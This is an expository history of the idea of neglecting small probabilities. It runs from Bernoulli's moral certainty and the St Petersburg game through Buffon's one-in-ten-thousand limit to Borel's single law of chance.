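# Ignoring small probabilities: Buffon, Borel and moral certainty

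## Moral certainty and the St Petersburg game before Buffon

Ignoring a small probability means treating an event as impossible because its chance of happening is very low, though not zero. Mathematicians have argued about this practice since the early eighteenth century. Some proposed a fixed cutoff below which a probability counts as zero. The French naturalist Buffon chose one in ten thousand in 1777, and the mathematician Émile Borel later turned the idea into what he called the single law of chance.

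The classical definition of probability comes from Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham De Moivre. It is the number of equally likely cases that favour an event, divided by the number of all equally likely cases (Shafer and Vovk, 2003, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*). The probability of rolling a six with a die is therefore 1/6. The expectation of a gamble is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, and mathematicians of the time took it as the gamble's fair price. If a player receives 12 écus (French coins) for a six and nothing otherwise, the expectation is 2 écus. Moral certainty is a degree of certainty short of proof but high enough to act on, and its counterpart, moral impossibility, is a probability too small to act on.

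### Moral certainty acquires a number

The phrase "moral certainty" is three centuries older than its numerical definition. Hubert's *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) attributes it to the Parisian theologian Jean Gerson (1363–1429), who coined it for Christians who suffered from scruples, an anxious fear of sinning in whatever they did. Gerson told them that someone who has examined his conscience and followed good counsel has all the certainty he needs to go to communion, and should act against any slight doubt that remains. If both sides look equally probable, he should wait until reason, advice or prayer tips the balance. Gerson attached no number to moral certainty. In a Latin passage translated in Shafer's *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (2024), he derived it from "probable conjectures, broad and figurative", and contrasted it with the certainty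 of demonstration.

Jacob Bernoulli put moral certainty on a numerical scale in *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing), published in 1713, eight years after his death. Sung (1966) translated its fourth part into English in *Translations from James Bernoulli*. In that part, Bernoulli defines probability as a degree of certainty, which differs from full certainty as a part differs from the whole. A thing is morally certain if its probability "nearly equals the whole certainty", and morally impossible if it is morally certain not to happen. If 999/1000 of certainty is enough for moral certainty, a thing with only 1/1000 is morally impossible, but a thing with 1/20 or 1/30 is still possible.

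Bernoulli did not derive a limit for moral certainty. He wanted magistrates to fix one, at 99/100 or perhaps 999/1000, so that judges would have a constant guideline and could not be partial. He used the higher figure himself when he considered a contract that a notary may have backdated. The notary had a bad reputation, stood to profit, and had sworn to an absurdly large loan, so Bernoulli put the probability of fraud at about 999/1000 and called the fraud morally certain. This is in some tension with the rule he states just before his appeal to the magistrates, which warns against taking the more probable for the absolutely certain. He justifies rounding up on the grounds that total certainty is rarely available and people have to decide anyway.

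Denis Diderot set a different threshold in *Probability*, an article in the *Encyclopédie*. He describes moral certainty as a probability so great that a wise man thinks and acts as if he had a mathematical proof. His example is the existence of Rome, for a reader who has never been there. He calls a thing morally false when the odds against it are ten thousand or a hundred thousand to one.

Bernoulli also needed moral certainty for a mathematical purpose. Nobody can count the diseases that might kill a man the way one counts the faces of a die, so he proposed to estimate the chances in such cases from repeated observation, and asked how many observations are enough. His model is an urn with 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones. An observer who does not know these numbers repeatedly draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back. No finite number of draws guarantees that the observed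 share of white will be close to the true share, 3/5. But Bernoulli proved that the probability that it falls within any chosen margin of 3/5 approaches 1 as the number of draws grows, so with enough draws it exceeds whatever level one accepts as moral certainty.

In his worked case the margin runs from 29/50 to 31/50, and he asks for odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the observed share falls inside it. He treats the two sides of the margin separately. For each he finds a whole number *m* that secures the odds, then converts *m* into a number of draws. With 30 white cases and 20 black in every 50, the calculation runs:

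- On one side, *m* must be at least log(1000 × 19) ÷ log(31/30), which gives 301. The draws needed are 301 × 50 + 300 × 1000/31, or just under 24,728.
- On the other side, *m* must be at least log(1000 × 29) ÷ log(21/20), which gives 211. The draws needed are 211 × 50 + 210 × 1500/21, or exactly 25,550.

The larger number, 25,550 draws, is enough for both sides. Each further factor of ten in the odds requires only 5,708 more, so odds of 10,000 to 1 require 31,258 draws and odds of 100,000 to 1 require 36,966. Bernoulli's bound is valid but higher than necessary. The normal approximation, which De Moivre and Laplace worked out later, reduces the 25,550 draws to about 6,500.

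To decide when to stop, an observer needs a threshold, here 1,000 to 1, as well as the theorem. Neglecting the remaining chance is fairly harmless in this use, since the worst result is a poor estimate. It becomes a problem when the neglected case has a prize that grows as fast as its probability shrinks.

### The St Petersburg game

Nicolas Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, described such a case in 1713, the year *Ars Conjectandi* appeared. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), an English translation of his letters, opens with the problem as he sent it to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort that September. In that version, a player throws a die until a six comes up. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified the game in 1728 by replacing the die with a coin. The game is named after the Petersburg Academy, which published the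 best-known paper on it in 1738.

Peter tosses a coin until tails appears. If that happens on the first toss, he pays Paul 1 écu. If it happens on the second he pays 2, on the third 4, on the fourth 8, and the prize doubles with each further toss. Paul's expectation is the sum of the last column:

| Tails first appears on toss | Probability | Prize in écus | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
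| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 32 | 1/2 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/2 |

The prize doubles whenever the probability halves, so every row adds half an écu to the expectation. Because the rows never end, the expectation is infinite. By the ordinary rule, Paul should pay any price Peter names to play. Yet Cramer observed that no person of good sense would give even 20 écus. At that price, Paul profits only if the coin falls heads five times running, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Otherwise he loses at least 4 écus.

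Limiting the game does not entirely remove the puzzle. In *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1761), Jean d'Alembert considered a game of at most 100 tosses, which the rule prices at 50 écus, and thought that nobody would pay this either. A fellow geometer had suggested to him that the expectation is finite because Peter's money is finite. Even with 2⁹⁹ écus, an implausibly large fortune, Peter could not cover the prizes beyond the hundredth toss, and the geometer put the fair price at 50 écus. D'Alembert replied that Paul would still think this far too much to risk. The geometer's argument is stronger if Peter has less money. If he has 2²⁰ écus, a little over a million, and pays out all of it whenever the prize exceeds that amount, the game is worth 11 écus. This price is far less absurd, though perhaps still more than most people would offer.

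### Two ways out

Nicolas Bernoulli blamed the rule of expectation itself. For the version with the die, he had tried a short cut, letting *x* be the value of the game. With probability 5/6 the first throw fails, and the player then faces the same game with every prize doubled, worth 2*x*. So *x* = (1 + 5 × 2*x*)/6, which gives −1/4, a nonsensical price for a game that can only pay out. He took the negative number as a sign that the true sum is infinite, which the series confirmed. In February 1714 he told Montmort that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they can yield a very great gain. He thought the same held for lotteries with one or two huge prizes, where a ticket is worth less than its share of the prize money. Montmort would not give up the rule. He claimed to have enough notes on the matter to fill sixteen pages, and later gave absent-mindedness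 and laziness as his excuse.

Nicolas Bernoulli gave a figure for the negligible probability only in July 1728, in a letter to Cramer. He argued that people refuse to stake 20 écus because they regard the loss as morally certain and the great prize as impossible. Suppose a sensible man considers it morally impossible to receive 20 écus or more. The prizes above that sum are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their probabilities, 1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on, add up to 1/32. He therefore treats a probability of 1/32 as zero. If each individual case with a probability of 1/32 or less is dropped, four rows of the table remain and the game is worth 2 écus. In 1732 Nicolas repeated the argument but dropped only the cases *below* 1/32, which keeps the fifth row and makes the game worth 2½ écus.

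He admitted that the limits of negligible probability are not precise and that there is no more reason to count a chance of 1/100 as null than a chance of 1/99. His slip from one answer to the other illustrates this weakness. His derivation is also circular as an explanation, since it infers the cutoff from the refusal to pay 20 écus. Had he started from a man who refuses to pay 10, the same steps would have led to 1/16. And 1/32 is a very large chance to call impossible, about thirty times his uncle's 1/1000.

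The exact limit has a fairly small effect on the value of this game. A cutoff that keeps the first *k* tosses makes the game worth *k*/2 écus. Jacob's limit of 1/100 gives 3 écus and his limit of 1/1000 gives 4½, and each further tenfold reduction in the limit adds only 1½ or 2 écus.

Cramer's solution, which Nicolas was answering, keeps the probabilities and changes the value of the prizes. He wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, and sensible men by the use they can make of it. Money's worth to its recipient is now called utility, and it need not grow in proportion to the sum. Cramer first assumed that any sum above 2²⁴ écus, about 17 million, would please him no more than 2²⁴ écus, which makes the game worth 13 écus. He then assumed that pleasure grows as the square root of the sum, so that 40 million écus please twice as much as 10 million. The expected pleasure is then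 about 1.71, which is what a sum of 1.71², or roughly 2.9 écus, would give.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, independently reached a similar theory and published it in Latin in 1738. It appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). In one of his examples, a very poor man has a lottery ticket that will bring either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The man would do well to sell it for 9,000, although its expectation is 10,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. His explanation is that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If wealth *x* grows by *dx*, utility grows by *b dx/x*, where *b* is a constant. Summing these increments makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth, so each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility, whether it starts from ten ducats or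 ten thousand.

For a player with no other wealth the calculation is short. Measure utility by the number of doublings, that is, by the logarithm to base 2. The prizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 then have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Multiplied by their probabilities and added, they give

0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + 4/32 + … = 1.

The game's expected utility is 1, the same as the utility of a 2-écu prize, so the game is worth exactly 2 écus to a player with no wealth. This is a limiting case, because Daniel counted the power to earn, even by begging, as wealth, and held that only a man dying of hunger has none. The game's value rises slowly with the player's wealth, to about 3 coins for someone with ten and 6 for someone with a thousand. Only an extremely rich person could sensibly pay 20.

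The cousins were answering slightly different questions. In 1732 Nicolas objected that the problem was about what one player owes another in justice for the advantage the game gives him, not about pleasure. A fair price in that sense cannot depend on who is rich. Cramer objected in the other direction. He could find out by consulting himself at what level of riches more money would stop mattering to him, but he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

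Utility offers a reason why the late tosses count for little, which a bare cutoff does not. But logarithmic utility gives a finite sum only if the prizes grow slowly enough, as they do here. If Peter instead pays 2 to the power 2ⁿ écus when tails first appears on toss *n*, each possible toss adds one unit of expected utility, and the sum is infinite. A cutoff always leaves a finite number of tosses, so it gives a finite answer however fast the prizes grow.

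### D'Alembert's doubt

Like Nicolas Bernoulli, d'Alembert concluded that one must treat a very small probability as zero and not multiply it by the prize, as he wrote in 1761. Suppose Peter pays 2¹⁰⁰ écus if tails first appears on the hundredth toss, and nothing otherwise. The ordinary rule values this chance at 1 écu, but d'Alembert held that whoever pays the écu will certainly lose it. He also raised the difficulty that had troubled Nicolas. If 1/1000 counts as zero and 1/999 does not, the value drops abruptly to nothing between two almost equal chances. Avoiding that drop would mean shrinking the larger chances too, by some law that nobody had found.

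D'Alembert called a thing metaphysically possible if it involves no absurdity, and physically possible only if it is also not too extraordinary to occur in the ordinary course of nature. He considered a hundred double sixes in a row metaphysically but not physically possible, and wrote that they have never happened and never will. His *Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1767) applies the same judgment to a coin that falls heads 100 times running. He granted that this sequence is mathematically as possible as any mixture of heads and tails, but rejected it because, he argued, nature does not keep producing the same effect.

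D'Alembert's claim differs from calling the run negligible. Someone who neglects the run accepts that its probability is 1/2¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, but chooses not to act on so small a number. D'Alembert denied that the number applies to real events. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, says that d'Alembert "muddled matters", and he did move from one claim to the other within a few pages.

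The claims lead to different predictions. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ players each toss a coin 100 times. D'Alembert would bet without fear that none of them gets all heads or all tails. By the ordinary calculation, the chance that at least one does is about 86 per cent. Nobody can run that trial, but he also proposed a feasible one, made up of many rounds of four tosses. He expected all heads and all tails to turn up less often than the other fourteen patterns, whereas the classical theory gives every pattern a probability of 1/16. He also accepted the implication that tails is the better bet after three heads in a row. But three tosses don't change the coin, and he offered no mechanism by which earlier results could affect the next one.

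In d'Alembert's most persuasive example, someone finds the word *Constantinopolitanensibus* laid out in type on a table. That person will bet everything that chance did not arrange the letters, although any particular jumble of them is mathematically just as possible. The bet is sound because a printer is much more likely to set a Latin word than any particular jumble. The word is therefore evidence of a printer even if chance could have produced it, so the bet does not depend on d'Alembert's claim that such an arrangement is physically impossible.

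A cutoff alone could not have given d'Alembert the result he wanted. Every sequence of 100 tosses has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, so a rule forbidding events this improbable would forbid them all, yet one of them has to occur. D'Alembert forbade only the uniform sequences, which meant giving up the assumption that all sequences are equally likely. Later proponents of Cournot's principle, of which Borel's single law is a version, kept that assumption and applied the rule only to events specified in advance.

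## Buffon's limit of one in ten thousand

Unlike d'Alembert, who had doubts about long runs, Buffon wrote that a coin can fall heads thirty, fifty or a hundred times in succession, physically as well as mathematically. He accepted the ordinary probabilities and asked only that people ignore the smallest ones. Nicolas Bernoulli had asked the same half a century earlier, working backwards from the price that people would pay for the St Petersburg game. Buffon instead looked for the limit in a mortality table.

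His argument appears in the *Essai d'arithmétique morale* (Essay on Moral Arithmetic), which he published in 1777 in a supplement to his *Natural History*. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates the essay's first 25 articles into English. The translators think Buffon very likely knew of Nicolas's explanation, since Nicolas had sent it to Gabriel Cramer, who introduced Buffon to the game.

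Buffon put the essay together from pieces written at different times. Ducel explains in *Introduction à la pensée mathématique de Buffon* that the articles on the St Petersburg game develop ideas from Buffon's exchanges with Cramer in the early 1730s. Buffon prints the note he left with Cramer at the time, which contains no cutoff. In it, he explains the game's low price entirely by the fact that money beyond a certain amount brings little extra benefit. He had added the cutoff by 1762, when he described it to Daniel Bernoulli.

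### The fear of death

For Buffon, moral certainty lies between doubt and physical certainty, which is the almost complete assurance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He admits that the space between them is wide and that it is hard to say where in it moral certainty begins. So he looks for a risk that sensible people already disregard. In article VIII he reasons as follows:

- Of all the things that may happen to people, death is the one whose chance affects them most.
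- A healthy man of 56 has no fear of dying within the next 24 hours. Buffon chooses this age because reason is then fully mature and experience has all its force.
- By the mortality tables, the odds are 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 will live more than a day.
- Hope and fear differ only as positive and negative do, so the same measure serves for both.
- Any chance as small as this, or smaller, therefore counts as zero, whether it is a chance of loss or of gain.

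Buffon rounds the figure to 1/10,000 and illustrates it with a lottery that has one prize and ten thousand tickets. A man who buys one ticket has no more reason to hope for the prize than to fear dying that day, so Buffon says that his hope is zero. If the man buys a ticket in the same lottery every day, one could bet him at even odds that he will die before he wins. That bet is roughly fair, so the man has about one chance in two of winning the prize in his lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with a hope of zero.

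The argument supports ignoring a one in ten thousand chance only when the outcome matters less than one man's death. If a sensible man is unmoved by that risk of dying, he should not be troubled by an equal risk of losing his purse. The argument does not justify ignoring an equal chance that a whole city will burn.

Daniel Bernoulli approved of the method but doubted the number. In a letter of March 1762, which Buffon prints in a footnote, he pointed out that people who are already ill are not free from fear, so the principle seemed to him to give 1/100,000 rather than 1/10,000. Buffon needs the risk of death for healthy men, who feel no fear, but his table averages the healthy and the sick, and most people who die on a given day were already ill the day before. If only one in ten of those who die was well the day before, the risk for healthy men falls to roughly 1/100,000.

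Buffon granted that the odds for a healthy man might be "a little more than ten thousand" to one, but thought they were far below a hundred thousand to one. He offered no count of sudden deaths to support this. He added that the difference, though very large, changed none of his main conclusions.

Buffon also considered the objection that people do prepare for sudden death. Someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, and a good man would blame himself for waiting a day to make arrangements that secure the happiness of someone he loves. Buffon replied that such people act out of honesty, for the other person's peace of mind, or for their own satisfaction, and not because they fear dying before tomorrow. He may well be right about their motives, but the friend worries about an unrecorded deposit largely because the man who holds it could die, and if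 that chance were really nothing, there would be no need to write the note the same day.

Buffon weakens his own case more in his reply to another objection. The objection is that people flatter themselves and hope on slimmer chances than they fear, so neither feeling is a good measure of probability. He answered that he was measuring the reasons for the feelings, and that a wise man judges those reasons by the probability alone. Yet his own evidence for the cutoff is a feeling, or the lack of one, since it rests on the calm of a man of 56, which can be mistaken just as a gambler's hope can.

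The man may be calm for other reasons, since he has lived with the risk for years and can do little about it before tomorrow. Over a longer period, the same risk clearly deserves attention. At 1 in 10,190 a day, he has about a 3.5 per cent chance of dying within a year, 350 times Buffon's limit. An insurer who treated each day's risk as zero would calculate no risk for the year and charge nothing to insure his life.

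In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet set a much stricter limit on the risk of convicting an innocent person that a just society may accept. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, reports his figure as a probability of 144,767/144,768, or a risk of 1 in 144,768. Buffon's limit would allow more than fourteen times as many wrongful convictions. A healthy man's indifference to his own death is a poor guide here, because the accused bears the risk but someone else decides to neglect it.

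*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables* mentions both limits and calls any such fraction arbitrary, but accepts that a person may find it useful to work out what risk his own temperament lets him disregard. The mortality argument supports such a personal limit better than it supports a rule for everyone.

### Fourteen repetitions

Buffon uses the same limit to decide how often something must happen before people may rely on it happening again. He imagines a man who has never seen anything before and watches the sun rise. When it rises again the next day, the man begins to hope that it will return, and each further sunrise doubles the odds. Buffon takes the world to be 6,000 years old, which makes 2,190,000 sunrises. He puts the odds on the next one at 2 to the power 2,189,999 to 1, a number with 659,256 digits, and odds of this kind are what he means by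 physical certainty.

Moral certainty requires odds of only 10,000 to 1. Thirteen doublings give 8,192 and fourteen give 16,384, so Buffon concludes that thirteen or fourteen repetitions are enough, although thirteen fall short of his own limit. He therefore treats a new discovery in physics as morally certain once thirteen or fourteen experiments have all confirmed it. He does not apply this to games of chance, where the causes vary from one trial to the next. A card that has won three times running is neither more nor less likely to win a fourth time. D'Alembert had got this wrong about his coin.

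Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English version of a work from 1814, rejects the doubling. He wrote that Buffon did not know the true way of reasoning from past events to future ones. Laplace's own method, now called the rule of succession, starts from an unknown chance *x* that could equally well have any value from 0 to 1. A run of *n* successes has probability *x*ⁿ, so he weights each value of *x* by that amount and averages:

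∫*x*ⁿ⁺¹*dx* ÷ ∫*x*ⁿ*dx* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After 14 successes, the probability of another is 15/16, which gives odds of 15 to 1, compared with Buffon's 16,384 to 1. Reaching 10,000 to 1 takes 9,999 successes. Laplace counts 1,826,213 days of recorded history and gets odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise again. He adds that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. In his 1785 encyclopaedia article *Probabilité*, Condorcet derives the same formula from an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions.

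Doubling is sometimes correct. Laplace also describes an urn that holds two balls, either both white or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If both cases are equally likely at the start, two white draws make the odds 4 to 1 that both balls are white. Each further white draw doubles those odds, so after fourteen white draws in all they are 16,384 to 1, which is Buffon's figure.

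His rule therefore makes sense if the only possible causes are one that never fails and one that works half the time. Laplace's rule also allows for causes of any reliability in between. A cause that works nine times in ten produces a run of fourteen successes about 23 per cent of the time, so such a run is weak evidence that a cause never fails. Buffon's fourteen repetitions are far too few for a new experimental result, where nobody knows in advance how reliable the effect is.

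### The price of the St Petersburg game

In article XVI Buffon gives two reasons why sensible people offer so little for the St Petersburg game. Probabilities below 1/10,000 count as zero, and very large sums bring little extra benefit. Because a cutoff that leaves *N* tosses makes the game worth *N*/2 écus, the different limits give these prices:

| Cutoff | Last toss kept | Probability of that toss | Value of the game in écus |
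|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 9 | 1/512 | 4½ |
| 1/10,000 (Buffon) | 13 | 1/8,192 | 6½ |
| 1/100,000 (Daniel Bernoulli) | 16 | 1/65,536 | 8 |
| 1/144,768 (Condorcet) | 17 | 1/131,072 | 8½ |

Buffon was right that Bernoulli's correction changes little in this game, since it adds only 1½ écus. But he argued for a price of 5 écus rather than the 6½ that his own limit implies.

Buffon begins, like d'Alembert's fellow geometer, with the limit on what anyone could pay. A game that ends on the thirtieth toss pays 2²⁹ écus, or about 537 million (Buffon mistakenly writes 520,870,912). He thought that all of France might contain about that much money. He therefore drops the larger prizes, which no one could pay, and values the game at 15 écus without treating any probability as zero.

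To get from 15 écus to five, Buffon turned to experiment. He had a child toss a coin for 2,048 games.

| Prize in écus | Games in the trial | Games expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,061 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 494 | 512 |
| 4 | 232 | 256 |
| 8 | 137 | 128 |
| 16 | 56 | 64 |
| 32 | 29 | 32 |
| 64 | 25 | 16 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 |
| 256 | 6 | 4 |
| 512 or more | 0 | 4 |

The translation by Hey and colleagues has 1,060 in the first row, which leaves the total one game short. The French text in *Œuvres complètes de Buffon* has 1,061. With that count the games add up to 2,048 and the prizes to 10,057 écus, or about 4.9 a game, though the trial is poor evidence of the game's value. Poisson, in *Buffon's Experiment*, an extract from a book of 1837, also has 1,061. He used the trial to estimate the coin's bias, for which it is good evidence. The 2,048 games took 4,040 tosses, so the side that ended a game came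 up 50.7 per cent of the time.

Buffon supported his average with a calculation. In 2,048 games, one expects 1,024 that pay 1 écu, 512 that pay 2, 256 that pay 4, and so on down to a single game that pays 1,024, with one game left over. Each of these eleven groups pays 1,024 écus in total, so the average is about 5½ écus a game. But doubling the number of games adds another group and raises the average by half an écu. The same calculation gives 4 écus for 256 games, 5 for 1,024 and 10 for 1,048,576.

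Buffon saw this difficulty and replied that a million games, at two minutes each and six hours a day, would take more than thirteen years (by his own figures, nearly sixteen), which is morally impossible. He said that five écus is the average between playing one game and playing as many as anyone could. He gave no reason why a person about to play once should pay such an average. If the child had stopped after 256 games, the same method would have given four écus.

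The average does not settle on a fixed value, because the expectation is infinite. As play continues, rare prizes keep turning up that are large enough to raise the average. Buffon's trial of 2,048 games produced no such prize, since no game lasted beyond the ninth toss. About four games should have, and the chance that none would was only about 2 per cent. A single game that ended on the thirteenth toss would have paid 4,096 écus and raised the average to nearly 7. The chance of a prize at least that large in a trial of this length is about 39 per cent.

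Buffon nevertheless took five écus as established and used it to measure the value of money. He supposed that whenever a prize doubles, its benefit is multiplied by a constant *r*. The expected benefit of the game is then 1/2 + *r*/4 + *r*²/8 + …, which adds up to 1/(2 − *r*). Setting this equal to 5 gives *r* = 9/5. Twice the money therefore brings only 1.8 times the benefit, and 32 times the money brings about 19 times the benefit. This estimate depends on the five écus, although Buffon called it independent of any assumption.

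In article XX Buffon returns to the cutoff and raises it to 1/1,000. He argues that death is so much more frightening than anything else that a 1/1,000 chance of any other outcome counts as almost zero. He thinks a strong man should draw lots without fear even if one ticket in a thousand is fatal. He then notes that the tenth toss has a probability of 1/1,024, neglects all the tosses after it, and gets five écus again, which he takes as confirmation. But 1/1,024 is below 1/1,000, so his rule removes the tenth toss as well and leaves 4½ écus. Two articles later Buffon drops the "almost" and writes that below 1/1,000 the hope is nil however large the prize, because anything multiplied by nothing is nothing.

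This higher cutoff does not fit well with the original one. If lesser fears justify a higher limit than the fear of death does, then the limit depends on what is at stake, and something worse than one man's death would require a lower limit. The agreement on five écus also does not support the two explanations in article XVI, which Buffon presents as working together. The declining value of money reduces the game's value to 5 écus without any cutoff, and the cutoff reduces it to 5 with money at face value. If both apply and the first ten tosses count, the result is about 3.3.

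## Borel's single law of chance

Buffon used his cutoff to price a gamble. In 1843 Antoine-Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician now better known as an economist, gave small probabilities a more basic role. He used them to explain how we can learn anything about the world from a calculated probability.

### Cournot's cone

Cournot's example is a heavy cone standing on its tip. This is mathematically possible, since the cone balances when its center of gravity is directly above the tip. But it falls from every slightly tilted position, and these positions form a continuous range. Cournot measured such chances by comparing areas or volumes instead of counting cases, and the one balanced position corresponds to a single point, which has no area. The probability that the cone balances is therefore vanishingly small, and Cournot called the event physically impossible. He said the same of a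 long series of trials in which an event's frequency ends up far from its probability.

He then made the stronger claim that probability theory has a meaning in the world only because such events do not happen. Shafer and Vovk think nobody had stated this explicitly before him. Any sequence of heads and tails is compatible with the belief that a coin is fair, so no result can refute that belief unless some results are ruled out. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability that the share of heads falls outside 45 to 55 per cent is about 10⁻²³. Someone who treats that as impossible and then counts 5,600 heads has to conclude that the coin is not fair.

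Strictly, a probability of 10⁻²³ is small but not infinitely small. Cournot did not think the difference mattered in practice. In a passage that Shafer quotes, he says that an infinitely small probability can only be an extremely small one, just as the tip of a very sharp needle is not a mathematical point.

After the Second World War, some authors began to call this idea Cournot's principle. It has two forms. In the strong form, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen on a single trial. In the weak form, such events happen only rarely over many trials. In Jacob Bernoulli's urn example, the strong form lets an observer conclude after 25,550 draws that the share of white pebbles drawn is close to the true share. The weak form implies only that most such series come out close. Anyone who wants to estimate the true share from a single series therefore needs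 the strong form, to rule out that the series is one of the exceptions.

The Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov stated the weak form. Borel and his younger colleague Paul Lévy preferred the strong one, as did Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are the standard basis of probability theory. Lévy argued that the notion of equally likely cases is enough for the mathematics but leaves probabilities subjective. In his view, adding the notion of a very unlikely event makes a probability a physical constant, which people can measure by frequency much as they measure length or weight.

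### The law and its scales

Borel called his version the single law of chance. In *Probabilities and Life* (1943), excerpted in the quotation collection *Félix E Borel* (2019), he asks how chance can have laws when people define it by the absence of law. His law is that events of sufficiently small probability never occur, or at least that "we must act, in all circumstances, as if they were impossible". This qualification turns a claim about what happens into advice about what to do.

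In *Valeur pratique et philosophie des probabilités* (1939), Borel set the limit below which a probability is negligible at 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale.

The human limit reportedly comes from traffic deaths in Paris. In a city of a few million people, accidents killed about one person a day, so each inhabitant's daily risk was of the order of one in a million. Parisians went out anyway and would have thought someone mad for staying indoors to avoid the risk.

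The terrestrial limit of 10⁻¹⁵ reportedly allows for the population of the world, which was in the billions in Borel's time. If each of a billion people faces a chance of 10⁻¹⁵, the chance that the event happens to any of them is about one in a million, the risk that the single Parisian ignores.

The cosmic limit has a looser basis than the terrestrial one. Borel introduced it when considering whether physical laws, such as Newton's mechanics or the laws of light, might be wrong. According to an account reproduced in the creationist blog post *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins* (2014), he took 10⁹ observable stars and 10²⁰ observations that people could make of them, which gives 10²⁹ occasions, and chose a limit well below 1 in 10²⁹. The method used for the terrestrial limit would have given 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10²⁹, or 10⁻³⁵. So 10⁻⁵⁰ is a round number with a wide safety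 margin, and the argument gives no reason to choose it over 10⁻⁴⁵ or 10⁻⁶⁰.

Borel had earlier proposed a far smaller limit. In a 1930 note on "universally negligible" probabilities, he wrote that any probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ must count as rigorously zero in every question about our universe. He added that a metaphysician might be interested that the probability is not exactly zero, but for a scientist the event is absolutely impossible. This is much more categorical than his 1943 wording.

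Borel's reasoning on the human scale resembles Buffon's. Both start from a daily risk of death that sensible people disregard, though Borel's is about a hundred times smaller. Both risks add up over time, and Borel's reaches nearly 2 per cent over fifty years.

Buffon's and Borel's rules differ at the larger scales. Buffon applied one limit to every hope and fear, and used it to decide what a chance is worth. Borel's law is mainly about what to predict, and its limit shrinks as the event has more opportunities to occur. A Parisian can reasonably predict that he will get home tonight, but the prefect of police cannot predict that everyone will, even though each person faces the same risk.

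### The typing monkeys

Borel's best-known illustration comes from physics. A gas has far too many molecules to calculate each one's motion, so physicists calculate what the molecules will probably do. Ludwig Boltzmann used this approach in the 1870s to explain why heat spreads out and does not become concentrated again. The reverse process would break no law of mechanics, but its probability is extremely small.

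This seems to leave physics with probable results instead of certain ones. In *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes*, a lecture for the 1928 congress of mathematicians in Bologna, Borel (1929) took up an example from the English physicist James Jeans. Nobody can strictly prove that a pan of water placed on a fire will boil and not turn to ice. To show how improbable the ice is, Borel imagined millions of monkeys trained to hit typewriter keys at random. They might reproduce every book in the world's libraries. This is not impossible in the absolute sense, but neither are the events that the laws of physics call impossible. Borel concluded that one should treat probabilities so close to 1 as certainty, and he ended the lecture by saying that water put on the fire never turns to ice.

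Borel's example of the monkeys is therefore an argument for trusting physics. People now often use it to make the opposite point, that anything will happen given unlimited time. That is also correct, but Borel was interested in what happens in the time and space available.

The probability that a monkey types a given text at random falls below Borel's limits before the text is as long as a library. The table gives the shortest text, and the shortest run of heads with a fair coin, whose probability is below each limit. It assumes a typewriter with 30 equally likely keys and a single attempt at a text chosen beforehand.

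| Scale | Limit | Length of text | Run of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ | 5 characters | 20 |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ | 11 characters | 50 |
| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 34 characters | 167 |
| Universal (1930) | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 677 characters | 3,322 |

By the same arithmetic, the choice of limit hardly matters for Boltzmann's purposes. If each molecule of a gas is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half falls below the cosmic limit with only 167 molecules, and a thimbleful of air contains more than 10¹⁹.

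### Borel and the St Petersburg game

Borel approached the St Petersburg game through betting systems rather than through his own law. In *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, Bru, Bru and Chung (2009) trace his work on the game over more than fifty years and find his mathematical solution in *Probabilité et certitude*, a pocket-sized book of 1950 for undergraduates. They describe the solution as part of a long study of martingales, the betting systems that are supposed to make a coin-tossing gambler rich.

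The simplest such system is to bet 1 écu on heads, double the stake after every loss and stop at the first win. Whenever the win comes, the gambler is 1 écu ahead. But if he can afford only ten bets, he gains 1 écu with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 écus with probability 1/1,024, so his expected gain is zero. More generally, no system changes the gambler's average capital in a fair game that must end within a fixed number of rounds. Bru and his co-authors credit Borel with anticipating this result, which became fundamental to the modern theory of martingales.

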